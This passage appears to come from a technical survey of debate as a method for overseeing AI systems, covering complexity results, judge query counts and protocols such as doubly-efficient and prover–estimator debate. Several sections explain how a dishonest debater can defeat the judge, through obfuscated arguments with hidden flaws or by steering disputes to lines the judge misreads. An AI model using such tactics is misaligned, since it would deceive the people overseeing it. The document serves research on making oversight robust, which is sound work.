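| Only the "yes" side forgets | NEXP | NEXP |
| Only the "no" side forgets | coNEXP | coNEXP |
| Both sides forget | At least EXP^NP | Between EXP^NP and the second level of the exponential hierarchy |

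The exact entry for one private question follows from two results. If the judge asks blank questions, the game reduces to the one-shot game, which is EXP-hard to solve exactly. Koller and Megiddo's algorithm gives the matching upper bound of EXP. The exponential hierarchy in the last row is the exponential-time counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy. The bounds for two forgetful players are from Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, as reported by Gutoski.

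Debate's place in the table depends on how the judge runs the debate. If both sides read everything, it belongs in the second row. If the judge questions the debaters privately over many rounds, it belongs in the fourth row, and if one debater answers through copies that can't see each other's answers, it belongs further down.

Every entry is also a lower bound on how hard the games are to solve. Suppose a protocol decides a language L in the approximate model. Each input x then defines a game whose value is at least 2/3 if x is in L and at most 1/3 if it isn't. Constructing the game from x is easy, because the judge and the rules are the same for every input. Anyone who could estimate the values of these games to within 0.1 could therefore decide L, so estimating them is at least as hard as deciding L.

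The same reasoning applies to choosing moves. Suppose an efficient program could play the honest strategy for whichever side it was assigned. Two copies of it could then play each other on input x. The side that is right has a strategy that wins with high probability against every opponent, including this one, so the results of a few games would show whether x is in L. So if no efficient program can decide L, none can play the honest strategy for both sides. This is stronger than the earlier argument about playing both sides well, because it only requires the wrong side to make legal moves.

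This hardness depends, for debate, on the widely believed but unproven claim that P and PSPACE differ, while for private questioning over many rounds it needs no unproven assumption. In both cases it applies to the hardest questions the protocol can settle. A debate about whether two numbers multiply to a third is easy to play, even under rules that also allow debates about PSPACE-complete problems. Protocols for computationally bounded debaters therefore restrict the questions.

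### A judge who reads 23 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) shows that a debate protocol can be powerful even when the judge does little work. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide every case correctly. The definition does not limit the debaters' power or the transcript's length.

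The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a circuit in which each gate has two inputs. Alice claims the output is 0 and writes down a value for every gate. Bob then names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points to the output gate if Alice has written a 1 there. The judge reads the name of the gate and the three values involved, and checks them.

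If Alice is wrong, Bob can always find a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If there were no such gate, the values in the first layer would be correct, because the judge can compare them with the actual input. The next layer would then be correct too, and so on up to the output. If Alice is right, she can write the true values, and every gate Bob names will pass the test.

In a circuit with s gates, a gate's name takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total. For a million gates, Alice has to write a million values, while the judge reads 23 bits, 20 for the name and 3 for the values.

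The debaters can also follow a single path through a circuit of AND and OR gates. Alice still claims that the output is 0. At an AND gate, she picks an input that she says is 0. At an OR gate, Bob picks an input that he says is 1. The path ends at a bit of the original input, which settles the dispute. The judge reads at most one bit more than the depth of the circuit. For a circuit of depth 20, that is at most 21 bits, and the transcript is very short. For a circuit of a million gates with depth 10,000, the limit is 10,001 bits, and the judge would read far fewer with cross-examination.

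Alice can also be cross-examined about the judge's computation. Any debate with a polynomial-time judge can end with Alice writing out that computation gate by gate and Bob pointing to an alleged mistake. A new judge then only has to check that gate. Since debate decides every problem in PSPACE, a judge who reads O(log n) bits is enough for all of them.

The exact class is PSPACE/poly, the set of problems that an algorithm can decide with polynomial memory and polynomial-length advice that depends only on the length of the input. Nothing beyond this class is possible, because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the earlier answers, can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions. If ℓ is proportional to log n, this number is polynomial, so the advice can list everything the judge might do. The debaters can skip any round the judge could never read, which keeps the debate to polynomial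 length.

The same count gives a lower bound. If the answer can depend on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs at least 20 queries, because 19 could reach only 524,287 positions. The paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" for inputs of this length, regardless of the problem. That figure is too low to be a guarantee, because the logarithm applies to the size of the judge's computation, not just the length of the input. If the original judge needs a circuit of 10^12 gates, cross-examination takes 43 bits.

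It would be hard to prove that a particular problem requires many more queries than the minimum. A function in NP that needed at least log₂ n + 6 queries would also need a circuit of at least 8n gates, but the best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5n, according to the paper.

Randomness barely reduces the number of queries the judge needs. A randomised judge who can be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries if the answer depends on all n input bits. This is compatible with the earlier result that a judge can settle PSPACE problems by reading a constant number of bits, because that result counts only bits read from the transcript, while this bound also counts bits read from the input.

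The number of bits the judge checks measures only part of the work of human oversight. In the paper's model, each bit of the transcript has an exact meaning in a circuit that everyone knows, and the judge checks it against a fixed rule. The paper leaves open how many queries a debate needs when the debaters have limited computing power or when some of the questions require human judgement.

Moreover, cross-examination reduces only the judge's work. The judge of a PSPACE-complete problem then only has to look up a gate and check one line of its truth table, but the debaters still have to find winning moves in the original debate. Deciding which of them can win is as hard as before, even though the judge now needs only a few dozen bits to declare the winner.

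## Which hardness results carry over to debate before a judge model

The theorems about circuit games assume that a circuit computes the payoffs, that this circuit is part of the input, that the input can grow without limit, and that an algorithm must handle the worst input. A judge model that scores debates on a training set of questions meets only some of these conditions.

### Judges with and without a circuit

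A judge network is already close to a circuit. It computes its verdict by adding and multiplying fixed weights and numbers that encode the transcript, and each addition or multiplication takes roughly 1,000 AND, OR and NOT gates. A judge with 7 billion weights that reads 8,000 tokens performs about two operations per weight for each token, or about 10^14 in total, so its circuit has about 10^17 gates. The payoff table of the token game, by contrast, has about 10^9,398 entries.

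*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves a general version for transformers, the networks behind current language models. If a transformer reads n tokens and stores each number in a constant times log n bits, a circuit of polynomial size can compute its output. The circuit uses threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. Its depth grows with the number of layers but not with the length of the transcript. For 100,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 17, so the commonly used 16-bit numbers fit the condition. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical system uses.

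If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the network runs once per token. The full circuit is then a chain of such circuits, deeper but still of polynomial size. If the judge samples its tokens, the random bits become extra inputs.

Nobody has a circuit for a human judge, which is why theoretical work on debate uses an oracle. The proof that approximation is complete for promise-S2p still works if the payoff circuit contains gates that query a person, but computing payoffs then takes human time. To tell a value of 0.6 from one of 0.4 in the token game, the verifier had to compute 4.7 trillion payoffs. At one minute per verdict, that would take a person about nine million years. A random sample of fewer than 1,000 pairs of messages would usually show which side is ahead, so checking two given lists is feasible. Finding good lists is harder because the NP oracle would have to determine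 whether any text exists that this person would accept.

Lower bounds on the number of lookups hold for a human judge but can fail for a network. Suppose a judge accepts exactly one 40-bit password. Someone who can only submit guesses needs about 550 billion on average, while someone who can see the judge's circuit may be able to read the password off it. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound for debate protocols in the first setting, where the judge can only be queried. They note that classical interactive proofs become much stronger when the verifier's computation is open to inspection, but they consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. A developer can train a network to imitate the human and inspect the network, but the results then apply to the network's judgement rather than the human's.

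Even when a developer has the judge's weights, the debaters may be unable to use them. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how many bits a judge must read when the judge is a language model whose structure the debaters can't exploit. If they could exploit it, Alice would first have to write down 10^17 gate values, and cross-examination would then let a person confirm that the network had computed its verdict correctly by reading about 60 bits. The verdict itself could still be wrong.

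### One judge for every question

In the hardness theorems, the payoff circuit can be any circuit, whereas a debate protocol fixes one judge and varies only the question. Some judges make every debate easy to solve. For example, if a judge always prefers the text with more citations, each debater's best strategy is to include as many citations as possible, whatever the question is.

The hardness carries over if the judge follows rules that the question lays down, and this takes very little skill. In the three-move game of the previous section, Alice chooses a bit x, Bob chooses y, Alice chooses z, and Alice wins if (x OR y) AND (y ≠ z). A question can state these rules in three lines:

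1. g₁ is 1 if x or y is 1, and 0 otherwise.
2. g₂ is 1 if y and z differ, and 0 otherwise.
3. g₃ is 1 if g₁ and g₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Alice wins if g₃ is 1.

The debate then ends with cross-examination, in which Alice writes down a value for each line and Bob disputes one of them. Suppose x and y are both 1 and Alice mistakenly chooses z = 1. The true value of g₂ is 0, so her only chance of winning is to write 1 there. Bob disputes line 2, the judge sees that y and z are equal, and Bob wins. If Alice had chosen z = 0, she could have written the true values and passed any check.

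Any rule computable in polynomial time breaks down into polynomially many lines of this kind. A single judge who can check one line is therefore enough for every game in the PSPACE theorem, and deciding which debater can win before this judge is PSPACE-hard.

The construction also covers one-shot games. Alice and Bob submit their messages at the same time, and Bob then cross-examines Alice about the payoff circuit's computation. Whoever wins according to the circuit can also win this second stage in polynomial time, so the value of the game doesn't change. Approximating the value of debates before this one judge is therefore promise-S2p-hard.

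The judge checks only one line, so if its error rate is at most 10% on every line, a side that should win for certain still wins at least 90% of the time. But if the judge reliably misreads a certain kind of line, a debater can steer the dispute there. The judge must also apply the stated rules even when the verdict seems wrong.

A transformer is well suited to checking one line, because a constant-depth circuit can look up a few values and compare them. Applying all the rules in a single pass would be harder, because evaluating an arbitrary circuit is P-complete and theorists don't expect constant-depth threshold circuits to be able to do it. A judge without the debaters' help would have to write out intermediate steps. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt, so a fixed judge can in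 principle follow any rules that a question states. The theorem shows only that such a transformer exists, and a developer would have to test whether a particular trained judge follows rules reliably.

### Models of a fixed size

PSPACE-hardness describes how the work grows as questions get longer. A particular judge model has a fixed context window, so it can read only a finite number of different transcripts. In principle, a lookup table could hold the best move for every position, and an algorithm using it would play perfectly in constant time. The table would be impossibly large, but complexity classes are defined without regard to the size of a fixed table.

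Checkers on an N-by-N board is EXP-complete, but the ordinary eight-by-eight game is a single finite problem. In 2007, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer announced that it had solved this game after years of computation and that perfect play leads to a draw.

A polynomial bound doesn't guarantee that a problem is feasible at a fixed size either. An algorithm that takes n^10 steps is slower than one that takes 2^(n/10) steps until n is close to 1,000. A developer who knows only a problem's complexity class can't tell whether it will be feasible for next year's model to play its debates well.

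Results with explicit constants apply to individual models. For example, the theorem on short lists holds for any single zero-sum game with a finite number of moves, whether the judge is a person or a network.

### Hard questions and likely questions

A worst-case theorem guarantees that some questions are hard, but training may never include those questions. The PSPACE-hard questions above describe artificial games line by line, unlike a question such as whether to go on vacation to Alaska or Bali.

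Rare questions also have little effect on the value of a game played over a distribution of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use payoffs between −1 and 1, so questions that come up one time in a thousand can shift the value by at most 0.002. An algorithm that approximates the value to within 0.01 can ignore them. A developer may not want to, because wrong answers to the rare questions could do the most damage.

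Some problems are also hard on typical inputs. The security of the RSA cryptosystem relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two randomly chosen large primes. If the training questions required debaters to factor such numbers, nearly all the questions would be hard. But the difficulty of factoring them is an assumption about one problem and one distribution, and it doesn't follow from worst-case hardness.

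*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues against looking for an AI system's advantage over people in worst-case problems. By the extended Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical computer, so even a very advanced system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, appears to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

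Learning has its own limits, which would remain even if P equalled NP. In the paper's model, the debaters don't know the judge and never see the correct answers, only one verdict per question. In one example, every question has the same correct answer, but the debaters don't know whether it is "yes" or "no". Each debate has four possible exchanges of arguments, and exactly one of them, which varies from question to question, leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Two cooperating debaters who choose their arguments at random get a correct verdict three times out of four, so they can soon work out the answer. The paper gives a strategy with fewer than nine expected mistakes, however many questions follow.

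Now suppose the judge also gives the wrong verdict on a random third of the questions, whatever the arguments. A verdict is then correct with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so it gives no information about the right answer. As long as this continues, any debaters will answer half the questions wrongly on average. A learner who saw the answers directly, with a third of them falsified, could still follow the majority.

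### Networks as pure strategies

PSPACE-hardness for many-round debates assumes that the debaters can use any strategy, including strategies too large for any computer to store. If the debaters are networks of a fixed architecture and size, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition allows, the set of strategies does not grow with the number of rounds.

Suppose each debater is a network with one million weights of 16 bits each. A pure strategy is a setting of the weights, which is a string of 16 million bits. A program can compute the payoff for two such strings on a given question by running the two networks against each other for the full number of rounds and then running the judge. If the judge is also a network, the whole computation compiles into one circuit of polynomial size. This turns the many-round debate into a one-shot circuit game in which each player's only move is to choose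 its network's weights.

Fortnow and colleagues' theorem then determines how hard it is to approximate this game's value when each side can use a mixture of networks. Neither they nor Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this consequence, but it follows from the theorem in a few steps.

The payoff of two networks is an average over questions, and there may be too many questions to list. If the training set is small, the circuit can contain a copy of the debate for each question. Otherwise, we can use a technique from Fortnow and colleagues' proof that MA lies in S2p. Alice and Bob each submit a string of bits along with their network, and a program turns the bitwise sum of the two strings into a question. Either side can make the question random by choosing its own string at random. Each can therefore still guarantee the payoff it could in the original game, so the value is unchanged.

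Extra bits in the strings can supply the randomness for networks that sample their words. They can also turn fractional payoffs into wins and losses. To represent a payoff of 0.7, the circuit uses the bits to draw a number between 0 and 1, and Alice wins if the number is below 0.7.

Debate before a judge model is an ordinary succinct zero-sum game, so approximating its value is in promise-S2p. The problem is also promise-S2p-hard if the judge can evaluate a circuit described in the question. The side that is right has an unbeatable message, so it can win with a single network that stores the message in its weights and outputs it. This works even if one debater sees the other's message before replying.

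| Debaters' strategies in a debate with open moves | Difficulty of approximating the value |
|---|---|
| All possible plans | PSPACE-complete |
| Mixtures of networks of polynomial size | promise-S2p-complete |

The drop from PSPACE to promise-S2p doesn't mean that networks can settle PSPACE questions with less computation. Suppose the correct side in every debate had a polynomial-size network that reliably beat all opposing networks of that size. The value of the network game would then give the answer to every PSPACE question, so PSPACE would equal S2p and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, which most theorists consider unlikely. So for some questions, the winning plan is probably too complicated for any polynomial-size network, and the value of the network game need not indicate the right answer.

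The mixtures can also be very large. With one million 16-bit weights per opponent, the theorem on short lists gives a list of about 555 million networks at ε = 0.1. Multiplicative weights would take about ten billion rounds, each with a new best response. Both figures are upper bounds, and many games need far fewer networks, but even then, finding each best response means training an opponent to perfection.

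Some protocols also need a much smaller ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly if play is within 0.01/ρ^(d+1) of equilibrium, where ρ limits how much small errors in subclaims can affect a conclusion and d is the number of levels in the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 10, ε can be at most about 2.4 × 10^−9, and the theorem on short lists gives more than 10^24 networks. The number of networks is still polynomial in the input length, because d grows only with the logarithm of that length.

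### Committing to one network

Developers usually deploy a single network, not a mixture. Suppose Alice must commit to one deterministic network, which always chooses its most likely word, and Bob can then choose any network to oppose it. The question becomes

"Is there a network A such that, for every network B, A's average payoff against B is at least t?"

This is a Σ2p question if the circuit can compute the average payoff, as it can for a fixed set of questions. A random sample of questions can replace a larger distribution. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average over a sample of about 4.4 billion questions can be within 0.05 of the true average for every pair of million-weight networks at once.

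The problem is also Σ2p-hard. Any question of the form "is there a y that works for every z?" can be turned into a debate whose question states the rule for checking y against z. Alice speaks first and names y, and Bob replies with z. A deterministic network for Alice always names the same y, so it beats all of Bob's networks exactly when that y works for every z. Choosing a single network is therefore complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This derivation uses the same type of game as Fortnow and colleagues' proof about multiplicative approximation, with the roles reversed.

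S2p lies within both Σ2p and Π2p, so the single-network problem is at least as hard as the mixture problem. If the two were equally hard, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

Committing to one deterministic network can also lower the payoff, as committing to heads does in matching pennies. A single network that samples its words can play heads and tails equally often. A large enough network could even contain many smaller networks and pick one at random for each debate. The Σ2p result therefore applies to deterministic networks, and sampling can recover some or all of the lost payoff.

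For some tasks, one deterministic network can replace a mixture without any loss. Fortnow and colleagues consider a game in which one player picks a circuit to find satisfying assignments. The other player picks a formula and an assignment that satisfies it, and wins if the circuit fails to find one. If small circuits for this task exist, their algorithm uses an NP oracle to produce a list of circuits such that at least three quarters succeed on any given satisfiable formula. A larger circuit can run them all and check each proposed assignment. For yes-or-no questions, it can take a majority vote. But a debater with 1,000 candidate arguments can't check them this way unless it can predict which ones the judge will accept.

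In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice also commits to a single strategy first. The Σ2p result concerns arbitrary rules, so it doesn't show that their protocol is hard to play. Under their rules, Bob can build an adequate reply from a moderate number of queries to Alice's network, without searching through all possible networks.

### Results and conditions

The table applies to debates that both sides can read in full, except where it mentions one-shot or private play. Its hardness results concern worst-case questions as length increases, so none of them shows that a particular model will find typical questions hard.

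| Result | Does it apply to debate? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short lists of moves are nearly optimal | Applies | Holds for any finite zero-sum game, including one with a human judge |
| Exact value is EXP-complete | Does not apply to measured win rates | The difference can be far too small to measure |
| Approximating a one-shot debate is promise-S2p-complete | Applies with a proviso | The judge must follow rules stated in the question |
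| Open debate over many rounds is PSPACE-complete | Applies with a proviso | The judge must follow stated rules, and the debaters' plans can be of any size |
| Private questioning over many rounds is EXP-complete | Does not apply | Both debaters see the whole transcript |
| Approximating the value over mixtures of networks is promise-S2p-complete | Applies with a proviso | Hardness needs a judge who follows stated rules |
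| Choosing one network is Σ2p-complete | Applies with a proviso | The network is deterministic and speaks first, and the judge follows stated rules |
| Best responses alone can require time of order √N | Applies with a proviso | The algorithm sees only payoffs and best responses, not the judge's circuit |
| An NP oracle makes approximation fast | Applies with a proviso | The oracle needs the judge's circuit, so a human judge is excluded |

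## Debate protocols in which honest play is cheap

The hardness results for debate hold when the rules and questions can be arbitrary. A designer who restricts both can create a game in which the honest side wins with little computation, even though the general problem is intractable. The original debate proposal doesn't guarantee this, because its theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. An honest debater with limited computing power can lose to an argument that both sides know is wrong.

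### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that the opponent can't locate, even when the opponent is sure that there is one.

A slightly simplified version of their main example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A primality test quickly shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but neither can feasibly factor it. Alice dishonestly claims that the number is prime. She argues that it has no factor in the lower half of the range from 2 to its square root, and none in the upper half. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, and Bob has to pick which one. Alice then splits the half he picks in two, and so on.

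The range contains about 2^1,024 numbers, so about 1,024 correct choices lead to the factor. If Bob could always choose correctly, he could factor RSA-2048. If he guesses, he almost certainly ends up disputing a true statement, and the judge sides with Alice.

A dishonest debater can also use Bob's excuse. When Alice gives a valid proof that the primality test works, Bob can reply that one of its steps must be wrong, though he can't tell which. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument that one side defends and the other doubts without naming an error. Any step the judge checks is correct in the valid argument, and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

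Barnes and Christiano call the factoring example simplistic, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that a search for factors is much harder to check than a proof about a test. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments had about 30 subclaims each when less than half of the tree was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single subclaim to side with the honest debater.

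Building an obfuscated argument takes little knowledge. To defend a false claim F, Alice can pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false; otherwise the first one is, and Alice doesn't know which. She can defend each assertion in a similar way with a new statement, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 subclaims, exactly one of which is false.

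Barnes and Christiano concluded that random checks can support trust in an argument when it is either small enough for the checks to find a single flaw or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate relies on small arguments, and two later protocols rely on robust ones.

### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a task as a program of T steps, some of which call for human judgement. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The program is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse those. The debate has three stages:

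1. Alice writes out all T steps, predicting the human answer wherever the program calls for one.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks this step and asks a person at most one question.

This is the same cross-examination that let a judge settle a dispute about a million-gate circuit by reading 23 bits, except that some steps now depend on a person. The honest side always wins, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human answers doesn't grow with T, and an honest debater's work grows only as T log T, little more than running the program once, because Bob can find any error by repeating Alice's steps.

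Alice can also propose the program herself and argue that it answers the question. The guarantee then holds only if an honest Alice already has a good proposal, and the stated amount of work does not include finding one.

People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to answers that vary at random. Suppose Alice says that three in four people would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. If Bob accepts it, the debaters draw a random answer that is "yes" with probability 3/4. To prevent either side from biasing the draw, the protocol combines random numbers from fresh copies of both debaters, as in the proof that MA lies in S2p.

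If each of these human probabilities is off by a small amount, the program's final probability of answering "yes" can be off by up to K times that amount, where K depends on the program. A program that asks one randomly chosen question has a K of about 1. If it asks T questions and needs a "yes" to each of them, K can be about T. The honest side now wins with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can increase, and the protocol needs on the order of K² human answers. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million answers even for K = 1. The machine-checked version of the proof has different constants. If K is larger than √T, the protocol loses its advantage over having people answer every question.

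The main restriction is that Alice must write out an argument in which a person could judge every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the protocol, explains why this can be infeasible. A model may have learned from its training data a quick way to answer a question, while an argument that people can follow might be as long as the training data.

Recursion would shorten the debate. Suppose the program has a million steps, and each rests on a judgement that would take another million steps to justify to a person. The full argument has 10^12 steps, but if Alice justifies only the judgement that Bob disputes, she writes about two million steps. Bob has to know which judgement to dispute, however. If exactly one is wrong and neither debater knows which, the argument is obfuscated again.

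### Arguments that survive small errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover–estimator debate for arguments too long to write out, along with a condition called ρ-stability. Suppose an argument has q subclaims and we answer each one wrongly with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and any dependence between the errors, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

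This definition comes from the paper's 23 July 2026 version. An earlier version used the subclaims' conditional probabilities instead of their overall probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake.

Suppose we accept that a drug works if more than half of 600 published studies soundly support it, and 400 of them do. The conclusion fails only if at least 100 of the 400 are wrong. If exactly 100 of them, chosen at random, are wrong, each has an error probability of 1/4 and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is at least 4. It can't be higher, because if each study is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of wrong studies is at most 400ε, and the chance that at least 100 are wrong is therefore at most 400ε/100 = 4ε.

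With 99 studies, the calculation gives:

| Supporting studies, out of 99 | Studies needed for the conclusion | Errors that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 50 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 50 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 |

A proof in which every step has to be correct is like the last row, and so is the usual split of a computation into a first and a second half, where q and ρ are both 2. A computation with 2^d steps takes d rounds of halving to reduce to a single step, so ρ^d equals the number of steps, and stability saves nothing over checking them all.

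Some questions have both stable and unstable arguments, and Alice needs only one that is stable. The Miller–Rabin primality test, for example, checks a number using different "bases". If an odd number is composite, at least three quarters of the possible bases show that it is. Alice can choose many bases at random, make one subclaim about each and let the majority decide, which gives a ρ of about 3. Each subclaim is still a long calculation in which every step must be right, so a computer should check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest using formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover–estimator debate for the rest.

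### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In prover–estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Before the first round, Alice answers "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes". Alice receives a small payment with the probability that Bob has given to her answer. Each of the d rounds then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's current probability is too high, about right or too low, and splits the question into subclaims.
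2. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the answers to the subclaims.
3. The protocol draws answers from this distribution and works out the conclusion they imply. Alice wins the difference between this conclusion and Bob's earlier probability if she named its direction correctly, and loses it if she named the opposite one.
4. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes his current one.

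After the last round, a person answers the final subclaim, and Alice bets once more on the direction of Bob's error. Bob loses whatever Alice wins, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

In the factoring example, suppose Alice splits the range into ten intervals. Bob can say that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This fits his earlier estimate that the number is certainly composite. If he had treated the intervals as independent, each with a 90% chance of being empty, they would all be empty with probability 0.35, and Alice could win money from the contradiction.

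Alice then picks an interval. If she bets that it is empty, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so on average she gains nothing. Bob doesn't need to find the factor, because Alice can't find it either.

Bob could also lie when Alice is right. Take a debate with one round and ρ = 4, in which the true answer is "yes". The opening payment is 1/16, the stake in the round is 1/4, and the stake on the human answer is 1. If Bob says that "yes" has probability 0, he saves 1/16. If he then describes the subclaims correctly, they imply "yes", and he loses 1/4 for contradicting himself. If he instead describes them so that they imply "no", then by stability at least one of his probabilities is off by 1/4 or more. Alice picks that subclaim, a person answers it, and Bob again loses at least 1/4. Combining the two strategies doesn't reduce his loss.

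Bob can dilute his lie by a factor of ρ in each additional round, so the stakes must rise by the same factor each round to expose it. Because payoffs are bounded, the early stakes must be tiny.

### A reward gap of one in 4.2 million

The opening payoff in a debate with d rounds is 1/ρ^(d+1). An honest Alice who can answer all the subclaims of a stable argument receives at least this much on average, whatever Bob does. If she correctly answers only a fraction p of the questions, some strategy for Bob limits her average payoff to p/ρ^(d+1), plus an error η that shrinks as he uses more computation.

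With ρ = 4 and d = 10, the gap between always being right and always being wrong is 1/4^11, or about one in 4.2 million. An Alice who is wrong on 5% of questions loses about 1.2 × 10^−8 compared with one who is always right, so the guarantee of more than 95% correct answers requires play within about 2.4 × 10^−9 of equilibrium.

The theorem also requires that Alice lack a stable argument on at most about 2.4 questions in a billion, and the same limit applies to questions with subclaims that she can't answer. She can lose an amount of order 1 on such a question, so if there were many more of them, the losses would outweigh the reward for being right.

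Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training gets a useful signal after on the order of ρ^d debates, about a million in this example. That may be optimistic if Bob is often uncertain, because the payoff in the last round can then vary by nearly 1. Detecting a gap of one in 4.2 million despite that much variation could take on the order of 18 trillion debates.

### A cheap strategy that nobody knows how to find

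Alice's honest strategy is explicit. She answers truthfully and picks the subclaim where Bob's probabilities are furthest from the truth. For Bob, the proof shows only that a good strategy of limited size exists once Alice's network is fixed.

The proof constructs Bob by gradient descent, a method that improves a strategy in small steps. Bob starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. If a small program that can run Alice's network distinguishes his probabilities from the true answers, his probabilities move a little in the direction the program indicates. Suppose Bob gives every number a 50% chance of being prime. A program that runs a primality test can detect the error, so the test becomes part of his strategy. No feasible program detects which interval contains a factor, so Bob's probabilities for the intervals stay spread out.

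With q subclaims and a permitted error of δ, this process takes on the order of 2^q/δ² steps. Bob's final strategy needs only the list of programs that changed his probabilities, so it is a circuit of limited size that calls Alice's network.

But each step compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which the debate is supposed to reveal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the algorithm "cannot be run", because obtaining the truth would take exponential computation. A developer would have to train Bob on the payoffs instead, and the theorem doesn't show that this works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he stays close to a best response.

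Bob's strategy is also efficient only asymptotically. The bound on his circuit size grows as q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question. With 12 subclaims per round, 1,000-bit questions, ρ = 4, d = 10 and η = 2.4 × 10^−9, this is about 10^34, ignoring constant factors. The complete tree of subclaims has only 12^10, or about 62 billion, endpoints. Since η must be smaller than the reward gap, the bound grows with depth as ρ^(2d), while the tree grows as q^d. The bound therefore improves on exhaustive search only if ρ² is less than q and the tree is deep enough. Because the bound is an upper limit, a much smaller circuit may be good enough.

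### Choosing a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues later presented a protocol for the same class of problems in which Bob doesn't estimate anything. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits her current claim into subclaims and answers each one. Her answers must imply the claim under a rule that both sides have accepted in advance, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
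3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds, a person answers the last subclaim, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

Bob's calculation amounts to solving a small zero-sum game. An imaginary opponent picks a set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong, Bob picks one subclaim, and Bob wins if it is in the set. If the value of this game is 1/ρ, complexity theorists call ρ the fractional block sensitivity. In the example with 600 studies, Bob's best strategy is to choose uniformly at random among the 400 favourable ones. If the conclusion is false, at least 100 of these are wrong, so he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the fractional block sensitivity at the true answers equals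 the ρ in their definition of stability.

With 12 subclaims, the opponent in this game has at most 4,096 strategies, so linear programming solves it easily. Bob only has to solve one small game per round, even though the whole debate may be far too large to solve.

If Alice's claim is false, her answers to the subclaims must contain a set of errors that changes the conclusion. Bob picks one of these errors with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another false claim. After d rounds, she is caught with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 10, this bound is about one in a million. Repeating the debate about 4.8 million times raises the probability of catching her to 99%, and this is far fewer repetitions than the 62 billion endpoints in the full tree.

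Obfuscation doesn't help Alice, because Bob never has to know which subclaim is false. In the factoring example, a factor in any one of ten intervals would overturn her claim, so the sensitivity is 10. If the limit is 4, she loses immediately. A short program could play Bob's part, so the protocol resembles the single-prover proofs in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

The theorem treats the judge's answers as the truth. If a person answered the last question in each of 4.8 million debates and got one in 1,000 wrong at random, an honest Alice would lose thousands of those debates. Bob could instead predict the answers, as in doubly-efficient debate, and show people only a debate in which he expects them to contradict Alice. But a dishonest Bob could then search the tree for a question that people get wrong.

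### What each guarantee covers

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover–estimator debate | Protocol based on fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an honest Alice needs | An argument short enough to write out in full | A ρ-stable argument and the answers to all its subclaims | A ρ-stable argument and the answers to all its subclaims |
| Work for an honest Bob | About T log T steps | A circuit whose size bound grows as ρ^(2d) | One small game per round, over about ρ^d debates |
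| Questions covered | Each question | An average over questions | Each question |
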